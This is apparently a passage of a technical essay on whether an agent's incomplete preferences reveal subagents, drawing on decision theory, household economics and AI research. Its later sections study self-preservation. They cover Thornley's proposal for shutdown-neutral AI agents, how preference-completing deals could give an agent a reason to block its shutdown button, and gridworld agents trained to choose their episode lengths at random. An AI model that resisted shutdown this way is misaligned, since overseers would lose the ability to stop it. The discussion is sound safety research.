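We can represent a group of n people as a network, with a point for each person and a line between any two people whose complete joint preference we know. If n − 1 lines connect everyone, they form a spanning tree, a connected network without loops. Each line gives the ratio of the two people's weights, so together the lines determine all the weights up to a common factor.

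Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, also use larger coalitions. If each coalition has a complete preference and a chain of overlapping coalitions connects everyone, the whole group has a complete preference too. In one of their examples, four coalitions connect seven people. The result assumes that for each person there are two options that differ in value only for that person. For Cara, these could be a plain pizza and one with olives. They prove that this assumption holds exactly when the members' utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that no one's utility is a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights.

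They give a counterexample with four people where any three utility functions are independent but all four together are not. The coalitions {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} have complete preferences, but the whole group does not. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, study options with several attributes and find that, under some conditions, it is enough for pairs of people to agree on a single attribute.

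The independence assumption excludes the redundant members we have been trying to detect. Suppose we replace Cara with Dan, who has the utility function u₁ + u₂. Ann and Ben still have the joint utility 2u₁ + u₂, and Ben and Dan weight their utilities equally, so their joint utility is u₁ + 2u₂. Even with both joint preferences, the group's utility could be

(2u₁ + u₂) + s·(u₁ + u₂)

for any positive s. Two pairs connect all three people, as before, but no longer determine how the group trades pepperoni for mushroom.

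To use this evidence, we must already know who the members are and what they want. It determines only their weights, which, like Harsanyi's, depend on how we scale the utility functions.

When the weights are determined, the whole group has a complete preference. So if the group's preference is incomplete and the assumptions hold, the pairs with complete joint preferences cannot connect everyone. In the two-member pizza committee, the only pair is the whole committee, which cannot compare pepperoni and mushroom, so this method adds no information.

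### Goods that only one member consumes

Economists who study households usually know what a family buys, but not which member wanted it. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, ask when purchases alone can reveal the members' preferences. They assume that we know the group's demand (what it buys at every combination of prices) and that its choices are efficient, so no affordable alternative would benefit one member without harming another. The group then acts as if it maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the weights can change with prices, for instance because higher wages give one partner more influence.

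Without further assumptions, many different sets of preferences lead to the same demand. Suppose two people with utility functions U₁ and U₂ share everything they buy, and each always wants more of every good. For a small positive number ε, define

V₁ = U₁ − εU₂ and V₂ = U₂ − εU₁.

If ε is small enough, V₁ and V₂ also increase with every good over the relevant range. Solving for the original functions gives

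U₁ = (V₁ + εV₂)/(1 − ε²) and U₂ = (V₂ + εV₁)/(1 − ε²).

Any change that benefits one of the new members and harms neither would therefore benefit both original members. The group's choices were efficient for the original members, so no such change is affordable, and the choices are also efficient for the new members. A continuum of pairs of preferences is therefore possible. In a companion paper, *Characterizing Group Behavior* (2005), Chiappori and Ekeland show that demand data are not even enough to tell whether the members share goods or consume them separately.

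The construction fails if each member has an exclusive good, one that only they consume. Suppose only Ann drinks beer and Ben doesn't care how much she drinks, so U₁ increases with beer and U₂ does not depend on it. V₂ = U₂ − εU₁ would then fall as Ann drinks more, so it cannot be Ben's utility. Chiappori and Ekeland prove that, apart from exceptional cases, one exclusive good per person is enough to identify both preferences in a two-person household that shares all other goods.

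In a small example, Ann drinks beer, Ben drinks wine, and they watch films together. The table gives the prices at which they buy four combinations of drinks, each with the same number of films.

| Combination | Price of beer | Price of wine | Price of a film |
|---|---|---|---|
| little beer, little wine | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| little beer, much wine | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| much beer, little wine | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| much beer, much wine | 2 | 1 | 6 |

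Let A be the amount of beer Ann would give up for one more film when she has little beer, and A′ the amount when she has much. Define B and B′ in the same way for Ben and wine. Efficiency implies that the price of a film equals its combined value to both of them. If it were worth more than its price, they could cut back on drinks and buy more films, and both would gain. The four rows therefore give

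2A + 2B = 4, 2A + B′ = 4, A′ + 2B = 4 and 2A′ + B′ = 6.

The only solution is A = B = 1 and A′ = B′ = 2. The method works because Ann's willingness to give up beer for films does not depend on Ben's wine, so the same A appears in the first two equations. If they also shared the drinks, A and B could change from row to row, leaving eight unknowns and four equations.

The exceptional cases arise when one equation follows from the others. If the prices in the last row were 1, 1 and 4, its equation would be A′ + B′ = 4, which follows from the other three. A could then be 1 or 0.5, for example, and we could not determine which from the purchases.

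In general, let μ be Ann's weight and 1 − μ Ben's, and let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts of their exclusive goods. The exception requires that

∂² log(μ/(1 − μ)) / ∂X₁∂X₂ = 0

for every combination of goods they might buy. Chiappori and Ekeland consider this extremely unlikely, since a tiny change in how the weights depend on prices would break the equation.

But constant weights satisfy the equation. If the household always maximizes U₁ + U₂, we can add a small function of the number of films to U₁ and subtract it from U₂ without changing the sum, so we cannot infer from purchases how much each person values the films. Similarly, if an agent has settled on one completion of its preference with fixed weights, exclusive goods alone would not identify the members of its utility set.

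Researchers can sometimes also observe a distribution factor, which changes the members' influence without changing their tastes or budget. This can make identification easier. Chiappori and Ekeland mention divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market. If members consume some non-exclusive goods separately, researchers may not be able to infer from exclusive goods exactly how the members divide their income, but they can still tell who gains and who loses when prices change.

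Chiappori and Ekeland also warn against relying on a convenient formula for the utility functions. In one model they discuss, of a couple's working hours and shared spending, the data determine every parameter only because the researchers chose a particular formula. Utility functions of other forms would fit the same data equally well.

The supposed subagents of a single agent seldom meet these conditions. In a household, we may be able to see that only one person wears a particular coat or has a particular hour of leisure, but we have no comparable evidence of which part of a single agent consumes a mushroom pizza. The committee {u₁, u₂}, in which u₁ cares only about pepperoni and u₂ only about mushroom, is equivalent to {u₁, u₂, u₁ + u₂}, which has a member that cares about both. We can rule out the larger committee by assuming that each member cares about only one topping, but then we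 identify the members from that assumption rather than from the agent's choices. We would also need to know how many subagents there are and have reason to think that their joint choices are efficient.

### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

The table assumes that a committee represents the agent's preference in the way the relevant theorem requires.

| Evidence | Further conditions | Strongest justified claim |
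|---|---|---|
| Rankings of sure outcomes | none | which pairs every member must agree on, but usually not the cone |
| Rankings of all lotteries | none | the cone |
| Choices from larger menus | the agent takes anything no other option beats | the cone |
| Choices from larger menus | the agent takes only members' first choices; no member is constant; we know everything it would take | each member, up to rescaling |
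| Choices from menus that contain all mixtures | Evren's axioms, including open-continuity | the closed convex hull, once we fix a scale |
| Joint preferences of n − 1 linked pairs | we know the members; their utilities are independent; the Extended Pareto Rule holds | the members' relative weights |
| A two-person household's demand at all prices | choices are efficient; each person has a known exclusive good; they share all other goods; no exceptional case | each person's ranking of bundles of goods |

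Even the most informative menus cannot reveal duplicates. An agent that takes any member's first choice behaves the same with {u₁, u₂} as with {u₁, 5u₁ + 3, u₂}, because u₁ and 5u₁ + 3 always rank the same options first. How often the agent takes each option doesn't reveal duplicates either. If it takes pepperoni twice as often as mushroom, it may have two members that favour pepperoni and one that favours mushroom, all deciding equally often, or it may have one of each, with the pepperoni member deciding twice as often. A household's purchases also don't show how many members have the same tastes, since two people with identical tastes who share everything buy what one person with those tastes and the same budget would buy. To count duplicates, we would need evidence from inside the agent or household.

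## What the representation allows one to say about subagents

Suppose we know an agent's preference over lotteries but nothing about how the agent works. The argument that it has subagents then goes as follows:

1. The agent's preference is incomplete but consistent.
2. Some committee represents this preference.
3. So the agent contains the members of that committee.

Given their axioms, the existence theorems justify step 2, but step 3 does not follow from step 2. Many committees fit the same preference, so even if the agent contained members, we would not know which ones. An agent can also have the preference without containing any members.

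For example, a program that orders pizzas could store a list of the five swaps it accepts: from plain to each of the other three pizzas, and from each single topping to both. The list contains no utility functions, and no part of the program favours pepperoni or mushroom, but the committee {u₁, u₂} still represents the program's preference among the four pizzas. One participant in the online debate about subagents pointed out that options can also go unranked because an agent lacks the information or computation to rank them. A diner who has never tasted mushrooms may have no preference between mushroom and pepperoni, but this doesn't mean two parts of the diner disagree.

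Whether the members exist affects what we should expect the agent to do. Suppose someone offers to swap the agent's pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza and a dollar, and later to swap the mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza and another dollar. If the agent has two members who favour different toppings, and each cares more about its topping than about a dollar, the one who favours pepperoni vetoes the first swap and the agent gains nothing. An agent without members may have the same preference but toss a coin whenever it cannot compare two options, so it could accept both swaps and end up with a pepperoni pizza and two dollars. The preference permits either behaviour, so we cannot infer the vetoes from it.

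The inference fails in the other direction too, because an agent with several parts can have a complete preference. A reader of Wentworth's essay imagined a mind with one part that wants pepperoni and another that wants mushroom, where the mushroom part can sabotage the rest if it gets nothing. This mind moves from pepperoni to plain, from plain to mushroom, and from mushroom to both toppings. A single utility function represents that ranking, although two parts produce it. Wentworth agreed that his argument depends mostly on how the subagents interact.

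### Behaviour and architecture

Wentworth's own claim was more cautious than step 3. He argued that we can model any system with consistent preferences as a committee, and he hypothesized that human behaviour approximates a committee's choices. He also suggested that if we could one day scan a whole human brain and calculate its preferences, we could test whether it contains one optimizer or several that negotiate with each other. He bet that the second picture would be closer to the truth.

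Another reader worried that such theorems might let us describe everything as a committee, which would make the description uninformative. The reader also objected that people who speak of subagents in the mind usually mean more than that the mind has incomplete preferences. Wentworth replied that we cannot describe everything this way, because no committee represents a system that would pay to end up back where it started. He treated it as a separate question whether a system that behaves like a committee is also built like one, and he gave an evolutionary reason to expect that it is.

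If a system is a committee of utility functions with vetoes, a mutation that changes one of the functions produces another committee, which still cannot have cyclic preferences. If the system avoids cycles in some other way, most mutations may introduce them. Wentworth therefore conjectured that systems seldom evolve to behave like committees without also being structured like them.

The program with the list of swaps illustrates his point. It accepts five of the twelve possible swaps between different pizzas. Suppose it pays a cent for every swap it accepts, and a mutation reverses one of its twelve answers. Five of the twelve mutations create a circle. For example, if the program starts to accept plain in exchange for pepperoni, it will pay to swap back and forth between the two. A mutation in the values of u₁ or u₂ never creates a circle if the committee pays only when some member gains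 and none loses, because every such swap raises the sum of the members' utilities.

But an agent with a single utility function can have the same advantage. Suppose it assigns 0 to plain, 2 to pepperoni, 2.5 to mushroom and 5 to both toppings, and swaps only if it gains more than 1. It accepts the same five swaps as the committee and keeps whichever single topping it has. Changing its utilities cannot make it go round in circles either, because its utility rises with every swap. Selection against going round in circles could just as well produce this agent, which has no parts that disagree. Lotteries would distinguish the two. The committee prefers a 1 per cent chance of pepperoni, with plain otherwise, to a plain pizza for sure, but the agent with the threshold would refuse that swap, because its expected gain is only 0.02.

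The number of subagents may also be a problem. One reader estimated it using a theorem about random partial orders. A world with N yes-or-no facts has 2ᴺ possible states, and representing a random partial order on those states takes a number of subagents that grows roughly like √N. With 10²⁴ facts, that would be about a trillion subagents. Another reader replied that real preferences are far from random, since people care about a few broad features of the world, so far fewer subagents might be enough.

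Some readers treat the committee as only a description of behaviour. Economists often use utility functions this way, describing a shopper as a utility maximizer without assuming that the shopper calculates anything. On this reading, the argument stops at step 2, and we cannot use it to predict anything that depends on real members, such as the vetoes in the example with the two dollars.

### What follows if the agent really is a committee

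Sometimes we have independent reasons to think that an agent is a committee. A company, for instance, may buy only what all its partners approve. Its preference then does tell us something about its actual members, if four conditions hold:

- The company has finitely many partners, each of whom maximizes expected utility.
- It accepts a change exactly when no partner's expected utility falls.
- We know its preference over lotteries.
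- The cone of its committee contains no opposed pair.

As proved earlier, every finite committee for such a preference includes a rescaled copy of each extreme member. The actual committee is one of these finite committees, so for each extreme member, at least one partner has that utility function, up to rescaling.

If the company has the pizza preference, some partner cares only about pepperoni and another only about mushroom. The company can't consist of just two partners with the utilities 2u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂, since each of them would care about both toppings. But there could be a third partner with the utility u₁ + u₂, or several who care only about pepperoni. We also can't tell whether the pepperoni partner cares more about the outcome than the mushroom partner does.

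The result needs all four conditions. For example, an infinite committee whose members have the utility functions n·u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + n·u₂, for every positive integer n, has the same preference, although every member cares about both toppings. If we know only how the company ranks sure outcomes, we cannot tell whether the partner who favours pepperoni also cares about mushroom. And if partners can have incomplete preferences, a single partner who cannot compare the two toppings could account for both u₁ and u₂.

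### Agents that are neutral about when they shut down

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving AI systems an incomplete preference so that they do not resist shutdown. He would train them to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown and its length is the time until shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines POST as the condition that the agent has a preference between two histories only if they have the same length. The definition in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* also requires that the agent have preferences between trajectories of the same length.

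In this proposal, to prefer an option means to choose it reliably, so an agent that sometimes takes one option and sometimes the other lacks a preference between them. A lack of preference can in principle be either indifference or incomparability. Suppose there are four trajectories, short-low, short-high, long-low and long-high, and the agent prefers high to low within each length. Then any two trajectories of different lengths are incomparable. If the agent were indifferent between short-low and long-low, transitivity would make it prefer long-high to short-low, which POST forbids. Similar arguments rule out indifference between the other pairs of different lengths.

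Suppose also that the agent ranks two lotteries only when its two preferences and the axioms imply their order. Then the following committee represents the agent.

| Trajectory | Length | Brevity | Quality if short | Quality if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short-low | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| short-high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| long-low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| long-high | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every finite committee for this agent includes two members whose utilities depend only on length, one higher for long trajectories and the other higher for short ones. The length function never contradicts the preference, because it gives low and high quality the same value at each length. It therefore lies in the cone, and since the committee is finite, it is a sum of members with positive weights, plus a constant. At a given length, no member's utility falls when quality goes from low to high. If any utility in the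 sum rose, the sum would rise, but it stays the same. So every utility in the sum depends only on length, and at least one must be higher for long trajectories. The same argument applies to brevity.

Read literally, this means that the agent contains a part that would accept any loss of quality to keep running, and that only the veto of an opposite part holds it back. But training can produce this preference without anyone building in either part. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves between squares. Their agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward never favours long or short episodes for their own sake, but an episode earns less if the agent has often chosen the same length earlier in the series. Since the agent can't remember those earlier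 episodes, its best policy is to choose a length at random and collect as many coins as it can in that time. The trained agents came close to this policy.

The length and brevity functions form an opposed pair, so the rest of the committee is not unique. For example, the member that cares about quality if the trajectory is short could equally well value both long trajectories at 5. With more than two lengths, even the number of members that care only about length can vary. If there are ten lengths, one minimal committee has ten such members, one for each length, and another has eighteen.

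The agent that Thornley ultimately wants ranks more lotteries than this committee does. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+. Roughly, this means the agent maximizes expected utility as if it could not affect the probabilities of the different trajectory lengths. Suppose the agent can either leave the shutdown button alone, which gives an even chance of short-high or long-high, or block it, which gives short-low with probability 0.1 and long-low with probability 0.9. Leaving the button alone is better at each length, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ prefers it. The committee in the table has no preference, because leaving the button alone lowers the chance of a long trajectory from 90 to 50 per cent, and so the length member ranks that option lower.

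No committee can represent an agent that satisfies both principles. Suppose that leaving the button alone still gives an even chance of either length, but quality is now low except with a small probability e. For every positive e, the agent prefers this to blocking the button. As e goes to zero, continuity requires the agent to rank an even chance of short-low or long-low at least as high as a 10 per cent chance of short-low and a 90 per cent chance of long-low. By independence, it must then rank short-low at least as high as long-low, which contradicts POST. So the agent violates continuity or independence, and the argument for subagents already fails at step 2.

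### Deals that complete a preference

Even if an agent does consist of members with vetoes, it may not keep its incomplete preference. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such members would gain by striking a deal. In their example of two friends sharing a pizza, John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David's are 1, 2 and 3. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, they could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

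Whether this helps both of them depends on the offers they expect. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 0.5. They are then offered anchovy with probability 0.2, pepperoni with probability 0.6, or nothing with probability 0.2. The table shows their chances of ending up with each pizza and their expected utilities.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John | David |
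|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Both give them up | 10% | 60% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/3 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Only John gives his up | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.7 | 2.5 |

David loses if both simply give up their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the deal so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. The third row differs from the first only in that 10 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni, which benefits both friends.

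The argument applies to what its proponents call strongly incomplete preferences, where the agent prefers B to A but cannot compare either with C. They argue that an agent with any other preference over finitely many states is a single utility maximizer, if we count incomparable options as ties. For example, we can represent the preference over the four pizzas alone by giving the plain pizza a utility of 0, each single-topping pizza 1 and the pizza with both toppings 2. Once lotteries are available, the agent's preference is strongly incomplete, because a slightly improved pepperoni pizza is still incomparable to a mushroom pizza.

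The argument does not need real members, and *Why Not Subagents?* also states its claim for a single system that commits itself in advance or modifies itself. An agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom and satisfies independence prefers the third row of the table to the first, whether or not it contains anyone like John or David. Real members can make the deal harder to keep, because David gains more if he keeps his veto after John gives his up, which leaves John worse off than without a deal. The friends therefore need a way to enforce their agreement, while an agent without members only has to follow its own plan.

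Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that an agent can follow a plan without having complete preferences. The table shows that refusing every swap between incomparable options can leave an agent worse off. The agent could avoid this by choosing a good plan before the offers arrive and sticking to it, while still having no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. On this view, the argument counts against the policy of keeping what one has, but not against incomplete preferences.

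Wentworth and Lorell call their argument an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. The friends ignore the future when they trade, yet they sign a contract for the sake of future trades. This makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process completes the preference for them. The friends may also disagree about which offers to expect. Suppose David expects the offers in the example, but John expects anchovy with probability 0.6 and pepperoni with probability 0.2. John then wants David to give up his veto at least one and a half times as often as John does, while David will agree to at most two thirds as often, so no randomized deal of this kind suits them both. They might still find another agreement by betting on the offers.

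Thornley's proposal prompted the question because it depends on keeping a preference incomplete. His agent is strongly incomplete, since it prefers long-high to long-low but cannot compare either with short-low. A deal could make it accept some swaps from long-low to short-low and others from short-low to long-high, without changing the overall chance of a short trajectory. But if it then prefers long-high to short-low, it may have a reason to prevent shutdown. Training need not encourage such a preference, and Cullen and colleagues' reward discourages it by favouring random choices between trajectory lengths. However, their gridworld agents are a weak test because they have no opportunity to sign contracts or rewrite their own preferences.

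### Subagents without vetoes

Subagents need not decide by unanimity. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what it predicts and what it favours. Several agents combine into one by weighted geometric averaging:

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

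The weights β₁, …, βₙ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so the formula takes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Lee and colleagues choose logarithms because language model training maximizes the log-probability of text.

Their Theorem 38 concerns any distribution P over finitely many outcomes that gives each outcome a positive probability. For any number of members and any fixed weights, at least two of them positive, there are distributions different from P that combine into P. To prove this, they choose all but one of these distributions freely and solve for the last.

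Suppose an agent chooses pepperoni with probability 1/2 and mushroom and plain with probability 1/4 each, and we split it into two members with equal weights. If the first member has probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the same order, the second must have 8/11, 1/11 and 2/11. If the first gives all three pizzas the same probability, the second must have 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The agent could therefore consist of a mushroom lover and a pepperoni lover, or of a pepperoni lover and someone with no preference.

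Lee and colleagues also prove that we can make all the members different from one another (Theorem 39), or fix some of them in advance and recover P by adding at least two more (Theorem 41). The unanimity rule allows much less freedom because it confines every member to the cone. Under geometric averaging, other members can cancel out any member's tastes, so we cannot use the agent's behaviour to rule out any member that gives every outcome a positive probability.

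Lee and colleagues consider a different kind of unanimity, in which every member's expected utility is at least as high under the group's distribution as under its own. They prove that all members can gain strictly when there are three or more outcomes, but not when there are only two or when the group uses ordinary averages of probabilities. Their Theorem 14 shows that if we split a member into subagents, the member may gain while one of its subagents loses.

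In the following example, A and B have equal weights. We split A into A₁ and A₂, each with half of A's weight.

| | Both toppings | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Expected utility under own distribution | Expected utility under the group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 91.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% | | |
| A | 83% | 16% | 1% | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| B | 83% | 1% | 16% | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| A₁ | 10% | 80% | 10% | −0.64 | −2.21 |
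| A₂ | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% | −0.03 | −0.63 |

Joining the group benefits both A and B because it makes the pizza they both favour more likely. The geometric average of A₁ and A₂ is A, so splitting A into these two leaves the group's distribution, and therefore its behaviour, unchanged. But A₁ and A₂ both lose by joining, so whether the group counts as unanimous depends on how finely we divide it. Lee and colleagues leave the question of when a split preserves unanimity to future work.

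The paper also applies the model to personas in language models. If training increases the weight of a friendly component but barely changes the language model's overall distribution, then under certain conditions it must also increase the weight of a component with opposite tendencies. This describes a real mechanism only if the components correspond to something in the language model. The paper does not claim that they do, and says they need not be circuits or identifiable personas.

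### What internal evidence would count

Switching off parts of an agent could distinguish committees that make the same choice between any two lotteries. Suppose we disable a part of the pizza agent that seems to carry the utility function u₁. If the committee was {u₁, u₂}, only u₂ remains, and the agent will give up a pepperoni pizza for an even chance of mushroom or plain. If the committee also included u₁ + u₂, the agent will refuse, because the expected number of toppings would fall from 1 to 0.5.

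Similar experiments could reveal duplicates. If two members have the utility function u₁, disabling one of them changes nothing, but disabling both does. The experiments would not reveal the scales of the utilities, since a veto depends only on whether a member's utility falls. To learn about the scales, we would need to find a process that uses the size of gains and losses, such as bargaining between members.

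But a simple program that checks the chance of pepperoni and then the chance of mushroom would respond to the first experiment as an agent represented by {u₁, u₂} does, and few people would call its two checks subagents. A stronger sign of a subagent would be a part that pursues its topping in other ways, such as by directing the agent's search for information or by making deals like John and David's.

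We could look for the supposed length and brevity members in an agent trained to satisfy POST by disabling parts of it. If disabling one part made the agent give something up to get longer trajectories, and disabling another made it do the same for shorter ones, this would be evidence for two opposed parts. If no intervention had such an effect, a single process that chooses lengths at random would be a better explanation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes Cullen and colleagues' results on agents' behaviour, which don't settle whether such parts exist.

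In some systems we know the parts because someone built them separately. Lee and colleagues point out that geometric averaging exactly describes networks that add up the scores of several components before turning them into probabilities, as some ensembles do. We can run each network in such an ensemble by itself and see which outputs it favours. In a single trained network, we would have to find the components first, and by Theorem 38 we cannot determine from the output probabilities alone which ones to look for.
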